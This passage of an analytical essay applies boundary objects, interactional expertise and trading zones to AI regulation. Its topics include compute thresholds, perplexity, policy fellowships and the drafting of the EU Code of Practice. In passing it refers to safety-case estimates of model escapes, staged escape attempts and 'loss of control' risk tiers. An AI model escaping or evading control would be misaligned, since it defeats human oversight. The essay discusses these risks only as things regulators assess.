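A regulator would stop relying on safety cases if companies kept the detailed versions and handed over only summaries. Anthropic has already removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's study of its progress, and it would have similar reasons to shorten a safety case. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, part of a university guide to boundary objects, warns that an object that connects two groups may not connect a third. A safety case might therefore help a company's engineers and managers work together but still be useless to an outside regulator.

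Readers can disagree about what counts as "safe enough," but a good safety case makes the disagreement easy to find. Two readers can accept the estimate of ten escapes and argue about whether ten is too many. If the estimate were only "low risk," both could approve the case, and they might not discover until the first escape that they had meant different things by "low."

### A number for engineers and lawyers

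A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model before extra legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets it at 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of serious harm across the whole EU market. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its definition of a frontier model, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

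For many common model designs, engineers can estimate the operations in the main training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European limit. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the limit.

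Nothing special happens to the model between these two points. Engineers would count operations even if there were no law, because the total helps them predict how much a run will cost and how well the model will perform. Lawyers need to know only whether the total has crossed the limit. Both groups therefore use the total, but the limit matters to engineers mainly as a sign of when they need legal advice.

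The two groups are also more likely to interpret a count of operations the same way than a safety case. They still have to agree on what to include, such as abandoned runs or the computation used to generate synthetic training text, but then they should arrive at similar totals. The legal thresholds differ, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold and below California's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with this by covering models that fall under either law and using the term "systemic risks" for the dangers in both.

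It is less clear that cooperation depends on the compute threshold. Without one, lawyers and engineers would still have to decide which models the law covered, but by discussing what each model could do. Some lawyers would then need enough interactional expertise to question the engineers' answers. The threshold is valuable because it saves them this discussion, but that doesn't make it indispensable. Its legal force also comes from the duties and penalties attached to it, so it belongs partly to the enforced type of trading zone.

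### When the number stops fitting

Critics of compute thresholds object that they measure an input, while the law is meant to address what a model can do. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train now, an equally dangerous one would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years and fall below the European limit. A developer could also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer after training, and those operations would not count. Conversely, an inefficient training run can exceed the limit and still produce a fairly weak model.

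Supporters can reply that the threshold is only a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Under the European law, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk based on other evidence, such as its test results and number of users, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally does not pose one. The Commission can also change the threshold as methods improve. California's law requires a state department to review the definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

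These provisions help keep the threshold current as the technology changes, but they also make it less simple. If regulators and providers argued about exceptions for most models, they would again be discussing capabilities, and the threshold would save them little work. Such maintenance is not unusual. Lee cites one case study in which boundary objects needed a fair amount of updating even though the organisation around them was stable, and another in which they failed when the organisation changed.

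OpenAI now favours rules based on capability. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national regulation of this kind in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI would base these limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations.

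Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Perplexity tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does, but it is harder to use as a common measure. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

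A calculation shows one way in which the comparison can go wrong. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose two models find a passage equally surprising, with a total surprise of 2,000. One model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800:

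- first model: e^(2,000/1,000) = e² ≈ 7.4
- second model: e^(2,000/800) = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2

The models predict the passage equally well, yet the second appears much worse. Laboratories could avoid this problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a test passage and keep it out of their training data.

Compute is therefore easier to agree on than perplexity, but it can become a less reliable indicator of danger. Perplexity tracks one aspect of capability more closely, but it does not yet mean the same thing in every laboratory. If engineers came to care mainly about the compute a model uses after training, they might keep counting training operations only because the lawyers needed the count for compliance.

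A compute threshold is more precise than a safety case's "safe enough", but it can also hide disagreement. One legislator may vote for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations because of the danger of biological weapons, and another because only large companies can afford to exceed it. They will not have to face this difference until somebody builds a cheap model below the threshold that could help make a weapon.

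### "AI safety" as a shared phrase

Groups can also share a phrase that they understand differently. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object because it gives communities a loose common understanding without an agreed definition. Wang compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as the prevention of unintended harm in ordinary use, including discrimination. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor later vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet one document's standard of safety without meeting the other's.

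Wang's evidence shows that the phrase is flexible, but Star warned that flexibility is only part of the concept of a boundary object. The two documents do not clearly share anything except the word. Grinnell and his collectors could understand a bird differently and still point to the same bird. But if one person calls a hiring model unsafe because it rejects qualified women, and another calls it safe because it can't help anyone build a weapon, they are answering different questions.

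President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a better candidate than the phrase. Wang notes that it covered civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors who train models. Officials with very different concerns could each use the parts of the same text that mattered to them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the government's testing agreements with companies continued, so at least that collaboration did not depend on it.

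The testing agreements did not depend on the word "safety" either. The British and American institutes both removed it from their names in 2025 and went on testing models. The renaming is about as close to an experiment as the subject allows, but it involves only governments and developers, who already had test results to exchange. The word may matter more to a coalition of campaigners who share little else.

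The strict test does not undermine Wang's main purpose, which is political. Wang calls safety a boundary object to keep its meaning open to debate, so that people who work on catastrophic risks can't define it for everyone. Wang cites Vice President Kamala Harris, who suggested in 2023 that explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner are an existential threat to the woman they show. Harris challenged the narrow meaning of safety at that year's British summit without rejecting the word.

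Wang also recognises that the same vagueness can hide a conflict. American export restrictions on advanced chips are mostly about competition with China, but officials can present them as a safety measure because they limit who can train powerful models. Someone worried about extinction might support the restrictions for that reason, even though worse relations with China could increase the danger. Because "safety" is vague, both groups can support the policy without discussing that trade-off.

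Vagueness causes less trouble when groups can work separately. Researchers who study discrimination and researchers who study biological weapons can share a conference, a funder and a name without settling which danger matters more. Vagueness becomes a problem when they have to make a decision together, such as whether to release a model that passes every weapons test but discriminates in hiring. If the funder or regulator always treats such a model as safe, the researchers who study discrimination will have good reason to stop using the shared name.

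## Learning the other side's language: policy fellowships

Shared documents need people who can explain them. If a developer rates a risk as low in its safety case and a legislator wants to know how low, someone in the legislator's office has to understand both the engineers' estimate and why the legislator is asking. Policy fellowships try to supply such people by placing scientists and engineers in legislatures and government agencies, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run such a programme in Washington since 1973. Among newer programmes, TechCongress places technologists in Congress, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who work on AI and other emerging technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

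These placements depend on interactional expertise, so how much a fellow can achieve in a year, and what is left when the fellow leaves, depends on how people learn a specialty's language and how quickly they lose it.

### Why reading is not enough

As president of South Africa, Thabo Mbeki read some scientific papers on the toxicity of AZT, a drug that lowers the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. He then barred the public health service from using it for that purpose. Martin Weinel, in a paper listed by Cardiff University, links this decision to tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies. Weinel classifies Mbeki's understanding as primary source knowledge, which an outsider can gain by reading a field's journals without meeting its members. It allowed Mbeki to present the claims of a few maverick scientists as a serious contribution to the debate, but it did not equip him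 to judge them. He may also have had political reasons for distrusting the drug, in which case better-informed advisers might not have changed his mind.

Specialists know things about a paper that are not in the text. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming that gravitational waves he had reported years earlier coincided with gamma-ray bursts. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls asking physicists what they made of it and finding that only he had read it. The paper looked respectable, but Weber had lost so much credibility that his colleagues ignored it. Almost twenty years later it still passed the automatic screening of an online archive of physics papers. Much AI safety research appears as preprints and blog posts, and a legislative aide reading it without a specialist's help similarly cannot tell which ones researchers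 have stopped taking seriously.

People learn this by talking to specialists for a long time. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) summarises the stages that Collins and Robert Evans describe. A newcomer begins by interviewing practitioners, moves on to discussion and eventually converses fluently. By then the practitioners take the newcomer's criticisms seriously and want to hear from the newcomer what others in the field are thinking. Collins has estimated that this takes months or years. During his most intense period, about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to almost every conference the gravitational-wave physicists held and talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner.

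Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015) argue in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* that classes are a poor substitute for spending time in a research community. A student can learn to solve textbook problems from a teaching assistant or through persistence, but people learn a community's unwritten knowledge only by spending time there. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte think Collins would be more likely than a partly trained physics student to recognise which problems matter to the field, though perhaps not to solve them.

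*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) shows what fluency makes possible by reproducing part of an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO detector project. A disaffected LIGO scientist had claimed that the project was building its large detectors before it understood the sources of noise. Barish replied that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already brought the noise down to nearly the level required, and that the full detectors, with 4-kilometre arms, would gain another factor of 100 from their length alone.

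A well-informed reader might have accepted this argument, but Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of reusing laser light that the full detectors would need. It had not, so the full detectors might suffer from noise that had never appeared in the prototype. Barish agreed, but he thought hard work would remove the noise and did not see it as a fundamental obstacle. Collins had found a real gap in the argument, but he accepted that the decision belonged to Barish, who would be responsible if it was wrong.

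Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, explains why an outsider can get this far. In a large field such as physics, each practitioner learns one or two specialised jobs and coordinates with everyone else by talking. An outsider who has learned the talk therefore lacks only the one or two jobs that any given physicist can do. Collins also watched committees make technical decisions and noticed that their members discussed the results of calculations and experiments, as congressional committees do, rather than calculating or experimenting in the meetings.

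### Testing fluency

The Cardiff researchers test interactional expertise with the imitation game, which Alan Turing adapted into his test for machine intelligence. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that the Cardiff researchers used to study blindness. A judge texts questions, usually six to eight, to two hidden people, a member of the group being studied and a pretender, and then decides which is which. If judges cannot tell them apart, the pretender has learned the group's language.

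Blind people pretending to see did better than sighted people pretending to be blind. The researchers' explanation is that blind people have heard sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind. The Cardiff group's experiments on colour vision and musical pitch, published in 2006, fit this explanation. Judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, because colour-blind people have grown up hearing others talk about colour. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, because few of them had spent much time with people who have it.

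Arsal and colleagues point out that some participants in the blindness study played more than one role, but its analysis treated their results as independent. In their version, blind and sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Separate judges assessed each account on its own. The new analysis distinguished judges' ability to spot pretenders from a general tendency to believe people, because a judge who calls every account genuine will be right about all the genuine ones. This stricter design also produced evidence that people acquire interactional expertise through immersion.

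Collins himself took the test closest to a fellow's situation. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine more physicists received both sets of answers and knew that one set was his. Seven could not tell which was which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. Two people guessing would both be wrong one time in four, so the result depends mainly on the seven who could not decide. Plaisance and Kennedy note that Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not spent time among the physicists, failed the same kind of test.

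In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more participants. One question asked which telescopes astronomers should use if an alert reached them a day after the event. Markers scored each answer from one (the writer does not know the field) to four (the writer does), so the maximum total was 32. The table shows the average totals Collins reported.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew the research | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
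|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew the research | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The groups were tiny, and the man who organised the test was also its main subject. Even so, the astronomers' result should worry anyone who recruits "technical people" for policy work. The astronomers worked in the same department as the specialists and had heard their seminars, but the specialists gave them only two points more than they gave the social scientists. A machine-learning engineer who has never worked on tests of deception, for example, may know little more about such tests than a policy analyst who has read widely.

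The third column shows that social scientists with no connection to the research gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so they could not tell who knew the subject. A congressional office without technical staff would probably do no better at judging whether its fellow was fluent in the relevant specialty. Someone who already knows the specialty therefore has to help select the fellows.

### Bodies, mathematics and outsiders

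Some philosophers doubt that talk alone can teach so much. Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that computers would never think as people do because they have no bodies to explore the world with. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied by citing Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, answered that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back. Selinger accused Collins of understating how much experts depend on their bodies, and challenged him to show how something with no body could become fluent in any language.

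Collins and Evans answer by distinguishing the group from the individual. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, so a society of lions would have no concept of a chair, but a single talking lion brought up among people could learn what chairs are. A language therefore needs a community that lives by it, but one person can learn it while barely taking part in that life. The strongest version of their claim is that such a person can become as fluent as a practitioner in any test of language alone. They offer this as a conjecture for others to try to refute, and concede that Sacks's account is weak evidence because he wrote it for another purpose. They also think the conjecture needs changing to allow for conditions that affect early brain development.

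Language models have since made the argument harder for both sides. They write fluently without a body, which appears to meet Selinger's challenge, but they learned mainly from text, whereas Collins thinks people acquire a language by living among its speakers. Whether their fluency amounts to understanding is still disputed.

Fellows have bodies and sit in the offices where the work happens, so the objection applies to them only in a milder form, which is that people may understand a language better if they are close to the work it describes. The steel interpreters whom Ribeiro studied spent much of their time near steel-making, and he has no doubt that this made the language easier to learn. Collins and Evans respond that people who spend more time around the work also hear more of the talk, so it is hard to know which helped. Fellows do not have to settle this, because working in a committee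 office exposes them to both the work and the talk.

The first test of Collins excluded mathematical questions. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book in which Collins and Evans set out their theory, objects that one such question would have exposed him immediately. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer would also rather have a physicist from another field assess a technical paper than a sociologist who had learned to talk about it, because the physicist would at least know how to handle data and instruments.

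The later test partly answers this, because physicists from neighbouring fields scored well below Collins. But none of its questions required a long calculation, so it did not test the skill the reviewer had in mind. Two physicists from another university also marked the answers afterwards, and one of them gave the specialists 25 points and Collins only 19. This puzzled Collins, who wondered whether his style had given him away. In a legislature, the ability to recalculate a developer's estimate may help someone catch an arithmetical error, and knowledge of the field may help them notice that the developer has estimated the wrong thing.

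Plaisance and Kennedy have the opposite complaint, that the test excludes too many people. Their example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research to challenge the rules for drug trials. Researchers assumed they had to show a drug was safe before prescribing it, while the activists argued that serious side effects could be better than no treatment for a fatal disease. The activists succeeded in changing the trials, but they would probably have failed an imitation game because they criticised the medical establishment and did not talk like people with doctorates. Plaisance and Kennedy conclude that interactional experts are valuable because they differ from the specialists, and that a test that favours people who sound like specialists will exclude those with the most to add.

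In their reply, Collins and Evans deny that anyone has to pass the game. Most of their experiments compare groups, and they accept that a real test can be unfair to an individual. But they insist on some minimum standard. Some parents whose children developed signs of autism soon after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccination believed the vaccine was responsible. They cared intensely about the question and had read about it, but this did not qualify them to decide what caused autism. Collins and Evans suggest asking how long a person has spent among the specialists and whether they can recognise, without help, which publications the specialists find credible.

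Plaisance and Kennedy seem right that a fellow is valuable for being different from the rest of the staff. Collins and Evans also seem right that an employer should check the fellow's understanding. An office cannot use a fellow's disagreement with a developer unless it knows that the fellow understood the developer's argument. It could check this by asking engineers at rival companies whether the fellow had stated that argument fairly.

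### What kind of go-between a fellow is

Politics moves faster than scientific consensus, as Collins and Evans (2002) observe in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, so offices need such people close at hand. A committee that has to vote on a bill this month cannot wait for researchers to settle whether staged escape attempts resemble real ones.

Collins once imagined that gravitational waves could cause cancer in people who live near power lines, to show how public safety stakes might change the value of someone with only interactional expertise. Physicists should not change their minds about whether they had detected strong waves just because lives were at stake. But an outsider who understood the field might persuade them to say more about their remaining doubts, since a possibility too remote to justify further physics research could still justify a precaution. A policy fellow can likewise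 persuade AI researchers to say more about a test result they consider too weak to publish.

A fellow can fit any of three descriptions in Collins and colleagues' scheme, depending on what the fellow does and when. In an invented example, a senator's office is writing a bill that would require developers to report "serious incidents", and its fellow used to test models at an AI company.

A fellow who writes two pages on how companies record incidents at the chief of staff's request has supplied a deliverable that an outside consultant could have produced. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte describe a similar division of labour in the study of past climates. Laboratory technicians wash and prepare samples without needing to know the theory, while the researchers who interpret the data have to speak the field's language, and only the researchers become authors of the papers.

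If the fellow instead sits in the drafting meeting and warns that engineers would take "serious incident" to include every failed test, giving the agency more reports than it could handle, the fellow is acting as a referred expert. The fellow is predicting how engineers will react rather than lobbying for what they want, and the office can keep a clause it knows engineers will dislike.

After a year the fellow goes back to the company. When colleagues there propose that each developer should decide for itself what counts as serious, the fellow explains why the committee would never accept that. The former fellow is now an ambassador, and has filled both roles, each for a different group. The second role began only when the placement ended, so a fellow who stays in the Senate never takes it on.

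Unlike Collins, who never built a detector, fellows usually do some of their hosts' work, such as preparing briefings and writing questions for hearings. They therefore acquire a little contributory expertise as well as a language. This may explain how a year in an office could teach them more than a year of interviews would, although Collins spent about ten years in close contact with the physicists.

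### After the placement

The typology implies that an office will lose the connection when its fellow leaves, unless someone else there has learned the language. An office that replaces its fellow each year always has someone to ask, but every newcomer has to learn the committee's habits. The AAAS programme has survived many changes of president and of party control in Congress, so a supply of fellows can be very durable even though each placement is brief. This does not show that any particular office learned enough to manage without a fellow.

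The share of fellows who stay in government is hard to interpret as a measure of success. Suppose that six out of ten fellows take permanent jobs with their hosts and four return to research. Six hosts keep someone who can interpret technical research for them, four hosts lose that person, and four research groups gain someone who understands Congress. If all ten had stayed, the hosts would have done better, but the research groups would have gained no one. A more direct test would be to check, a year after a fellow has left, whether the host office's staff still question developers' claims in the same detail and know which specialist to call about a given test.

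Keeping the fellow has a drawback too, because interactional expertise fades. By 2015 Collins was attending about one physics meeting a year. One question in his second test was why a future detector should be underground. He thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by moving air, which a shallow site would achieve. He marked the physicists down for giving a different answer, but they were right. Over the previous decade they had come to see tiny ripples in the ground as the serious problem, which calls for a much deeper site, and he had missed the change.

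Collins found such gaps easy to repair with a short conversation. Losing touch with the people was worse, because he could not judge how seriously to take an email without knowing its writer. In 104 emails he had saved from the first two days after the first gravitational-wave detection, he found 45 writers and roughly knew only 20 of them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

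New researchers enter AI quickly, so a former engineer who has spent three years in a Senate office may be relying on outdated views about whose results to trust. The office is unlikely to notice, because the engineer will still sound like an expert to its staff. Regular visits to laboratories and conferences would slow this loss of current knowledge. A fellow who leaves for a laboratory loses touch with Congress in the same way, and an election can replace the people the fellow knew there all at once.

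### Who pays

Scientific societies pay many of the AAAS fellows in Congress, and federal agencies generally pay those in the executive branch. Horizon relies mainly on philanthropy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows in offices working on AI policy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker financed mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics feared that the fellows would direct attention towards future catastrophic risks and away from existing harms, and that strict licensing rules would favour leading AI companies with links to the funder. Later that year Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies had helped pay for a group of AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate.

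Both programmes denied that donors controlled the fellows. Horizon says it does not direct their work during placements, and AAAS said that the companies had no influence over its fellows. These replies address the fear that donors might instruct fellows, but they do not fully answer a concern about selection. If a programme chooses people who already share a donor's priorities, the donor has no need to instruct them.

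The concern is greater because a referred expert has to represent "the technical community", which is not a single group. A researcher who studies discrimination in hiring software and one who studies whether models could help make biological weapons would give a senator different accounts of what engineers worry about, even if both were honest. If one programme supplies most of an office's technical staff, the office may mistake that programme's part of the field for the whole.

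Programmes can reasonably answer that every source of advice has this problem. Without fellows, many offices would rely more on company lobbyists, whose employers do tell them what to say. Offices also choose their fellows and can ignore them. This protects an office only if it knows where a fellow comes from, just as Collins needed to know who had written an email before deciding how much weight to give it. An office that knows who is paying can seek a second opinion from someone with a different funder. If fellows from differently funded programmes gave similar advice on the same draft bill, the critics' case would be considerably weaker.

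### Interpreters who keep the sides apart

Policy fellowships are based on the assumption that cooperation improves when each side understands the other better. Ribeiro's account of interpreters in the steel industry gives a reason to doubt this. In his view, the interpreters kept relations cordial by acting as buffers between the two sides.

A fellow could do something similar. When an engineer says privately that a draft bill is ignorant, the fellow can tell the committee that one of the bill's definitions will not work. When a senator calls a company reckless, the fellow can tell the engineers which safeguard the senator wants to see. Both sides get the information they need without the insult, and are more likely to attend the next meeting. Over several years this might preserve more goodwill than complete frankness would.

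However, misunderstandings come to light more quickly in steel-making than in legislation. The steel may come out wrong if an interpreter softens an instruction too much, and both companies will want to know why. If a fellow smooths over a disagreement about what "serious incident" means, the bill may pass with each side believing it got its own definition, and nobody will find out until a company fails to report something. Both of the interpreters' companies also wanted the technology to work, whereas a developer may hope the law fails.

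A fellow acting as a buffer can therefore soften the tone of a message more safely than its substance. The fellow can leave out the word "ignorant", but both sides need to see the disputed definition and approve the same wording. Buffers also make a collaboration depend more on the people who provide them. Two groups that have never learned to talk to each other cannot easily start when their interpreter resigns, and an interpreter whose job exists because of the barrier has little reason to remove it. Long-serving go-betweens like those Ribeiro describes may well prevent conflict for decades, but a fellow who will leave within a year should probably spend some of that time introducing the two sides to each other.

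## Building a joint language: the drafting of the EU Code of Practice

Two groups that developed a joint language would depend less on go-betweens such as policy fellows. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI looks like a large attempt to build one. The Code describes how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Engineers, lawyers, officials and campaigners argued over its wording from September 2024 until July 2025. They produced a document, but it is less clear whether they also produced a joint language, which could outlast the document if people kept learning it.

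### Four tests for a joint language

Collins and colleagues take biochemistry as their model of an interlanguage, but everyone already knows that biochemistry succeeded. For a language that is still forming, Galison's histories suggest four tests:

- Some of its terms have a meaning that neither parent group had before.
- Speakers have rules for combining the terms, so they can make statements that nobody taught them.
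- Newcomers learn it as part of their training.
- People use it for work outside the project that created it.

A jargon passes little more than the first test, and a pidgin passes the first two. The language of wartime radar passed all four tests once it had courses and a handbook.

Groups can also trade using existing terms. Galison gives the example of a rule for synchronising distant clocks that interested the mathematician Henri Poincaré around 1900. One station sends a signal at noon, and the other sets its clock to noon plus T when the signal arrives, where T is the signal's travel time. French military map-makers followed this rule every day, and Poincaré used it in both his physics and his philosophy. Galison sees no reason to say that the rule belongs to one field and the others borrowed it. But groups that share a rule they all understand already have overlapping languages, so new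 terms are better evidence that they are building a new joint language.

### A programming language as a pidgin

*The evolution of BioBike* (Shrager, 2007) describes a project small enough to show how these tests apply. Jeff Shrager, a computer and cognitive scientist, retrained as a molecular biologist and joined a laboratory in 2000. Biologists there needed more and more computing, but few could program, and most programmers knew no biology. The usual solution was for biologists to set a goal and for programmers to deliver a result, manipulating strings of letters without having to know what the letters stood for.

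Shrager and the software engineer JP Massar instead built a website, later called BioBike, where both groups could write programs in a version of the language Lisp and add new words to it. The biologist Jeff Elhai then developed a simpler dialect for other biologists.

In October 2004 a biologist in Michigan with very little programming experience asked the group for help. He wanted to find the housekeeping genes, which keep cells running, in a bacterium called Anabaena 7120, but only those longer than 3,000 letters of DNA. Shrager first looked for long genes of all kinds. He found 176 when he subtracted each gene's start position from its end position, but 172 when he counted the letters in each gene.

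He had forgotten that bacterial genomes are circular. On a circle of 6 million letters, a gene that runs from position 5,999,901 past the end to position 400 is only 500 letters long, but subtracting one position from the other makes it look almost 6 million letters long. Massar wrote to explain the mistake nine minutes after asking Elhai what housekeeping genes were.

The next day Massar sent the biologist a working program. It defined a noun, "housekeeping-genes", and a verb, "is-a7120-gene", which checks whether a gene belongs to that bacterium. The program applied the verb to the noun to produce the list of genes, which it could then sort by length. Shrager argues that these words belonged to neither biology nor programming, and once Massar had defined them, anyone on BioBike could use them.

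BioBike therefore passes the tests of new terms and rules. There is some evidence that it also passes the test about newcomers, since the Michigan biologist had written most of a correct program before asking for help. Shrager, who was judging a project he had founded, still only hoped for wider use in 2007, when he wrote that biologists might someday use BioBike or something like it.

His account usefully complicates the typology by showing that a single item can fit two of its categories. A BioBike function is a word in the pidgin, but it is also a boundary object, because a biologist can use it to study genes while a programmer works on making it faster.

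Working through a computer also forced BioBike's users to establish what a term meant, an advantage that people drafting a law do not have. Biologists use "orthology", a relation between genes in different species that descend from one ancestral gene, in several senses. BioBike's software could use only one, and a computer scientist who needed the function had to find out which. People can sign a legal text without finding out which sense of a term it uses.

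### A thousand participants and thirteen authors

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the AI Office invited participants to join the drafting in July 2024, and that nearly 1,000 attended the opening meeting on 30 September. They included model developers, companies that build on those models, copyright holders, academics and campaign groups. An earlier consultation had received more than 430 responses.

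Participants divided into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce that risk, and company governance. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

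The chairs and vice-chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants could comment on each draft at a meeting or in writing. The final version was due in the spring but came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the companies' legal duties began. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits it to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

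Those numbers make it unlikely that the participants as a whole developed a joint language. An even split would have put about 250 people in each working group, and giving each of them two minutes to speak would have taken more than eight hours. By contrast, four people on BioBike spent two days discussing one biologist's question. If a joint language did form, it was probably among the 13 experts, who had to read the comments and agree on wording.

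The experts in charge of the safety and security chapter were well placed to build a joint language. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They had nine months, much longer than most committees spend on a text, though far less than the years Collins spent among physicists.

The third draft contained 16 safety and security commitments, and the final version has ten. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology changed. The experts had to find wording that told lawyers what would breach a commitment and let engineers replace a test that no longer worked.

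### What happened to "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" came from the law. In financial regulation it means the danger that one failure, such as a bank's collapse, will bring down much of the system. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applied it to very large online platforms. The AI Act then used it for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on those models. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

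AI engineers more often talked about dangerous capabilities, because they could test for those. Several companies had already published policies with capability thresholds, beyond which a model would need stronger safeguards. The drafts do not attribute sentences to participants, so one can only infer who contributed an idea from who used it beforehand.

The first draft turned the legal definition into a list of six risks that companies would have to treat as systemic:

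- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- the automated use of models for AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, the compulsory list of risks had shrunk to four. The automation of AI research no longer had its own entry, and discrimination had moved to a group of other risks for companies to consider. The final text kept the shorter list but replaced the broader wording with "harmful manipulation". It also requires companies to look for further systemic risks from their own models.

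A lawyer starting from the Act's definition of "systemic risk" might have expected the compulsory list to include threats to fundamental rights, but the four risks that remained are closer to what AI safety researchers already studied. "Loss of control" is the researchers' own phrase, and it is now defined in a document that regulators use. The drafting therefore brought the broad legal term "systemic risk" closer to the researchers' meaning.

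The engineers' capability thresholds also changed, because they gained a legal use. The final chapter asks companies to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level, so the company has to say in advance what it would treat as more dangerous.

The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, shows how the terms fit together. It defines tiers for each risk and describes the safeguards each tier requires. Under its procedure, a company identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

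A developer might define two tiers for cyber offence. A tier 1 model can help a beginner repeat known attacks. A tier 2 model can find unknown flaws in common software, and the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants to use it for hacking. If tests place a new model in tier 2, an engineer can work out from these rules that a smaller version needs the same checks if it also finds unknown flaws. A lawyer can work out that releasing the smaller version without the checks would break a commitment. Both can reach these conclusions even if nobody has discussed that version or written down how to treat it.

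The Code gave "systemic risk" and "capability threshold" slightly new meanings. When a signatory reports that its model has reached tier 2, it gives a test result and also accepts a duty that a regulator can check. The change is modest because company policies already linked capabilities to safeguards, but under the Code that link became part of how a company shows that it is obeying the law.

The two professions may still read other phrases very differently. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A lawyer might accept a clean set of tests as conclusive. But if a dangerous behaviour never appears in 300 independent trials, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs less than about 1% of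 the time. A behaviour with a 1% rate would fail to appear in all 300 trials about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. More trials would lower the limit but never bring it to zero.

The result loosely resembles the pattern Galison suspected in radar, where the more powerful group supplied terms and the weaker one supplied methods. Here the term "systemic risk" came from the law, and much of the procedure for assessing it came from engineers. But this fits the pattern only if regulators are the stronger side, which is unclear because they have more legal power than the companies but know much less about the models.

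### Pressure, object or language

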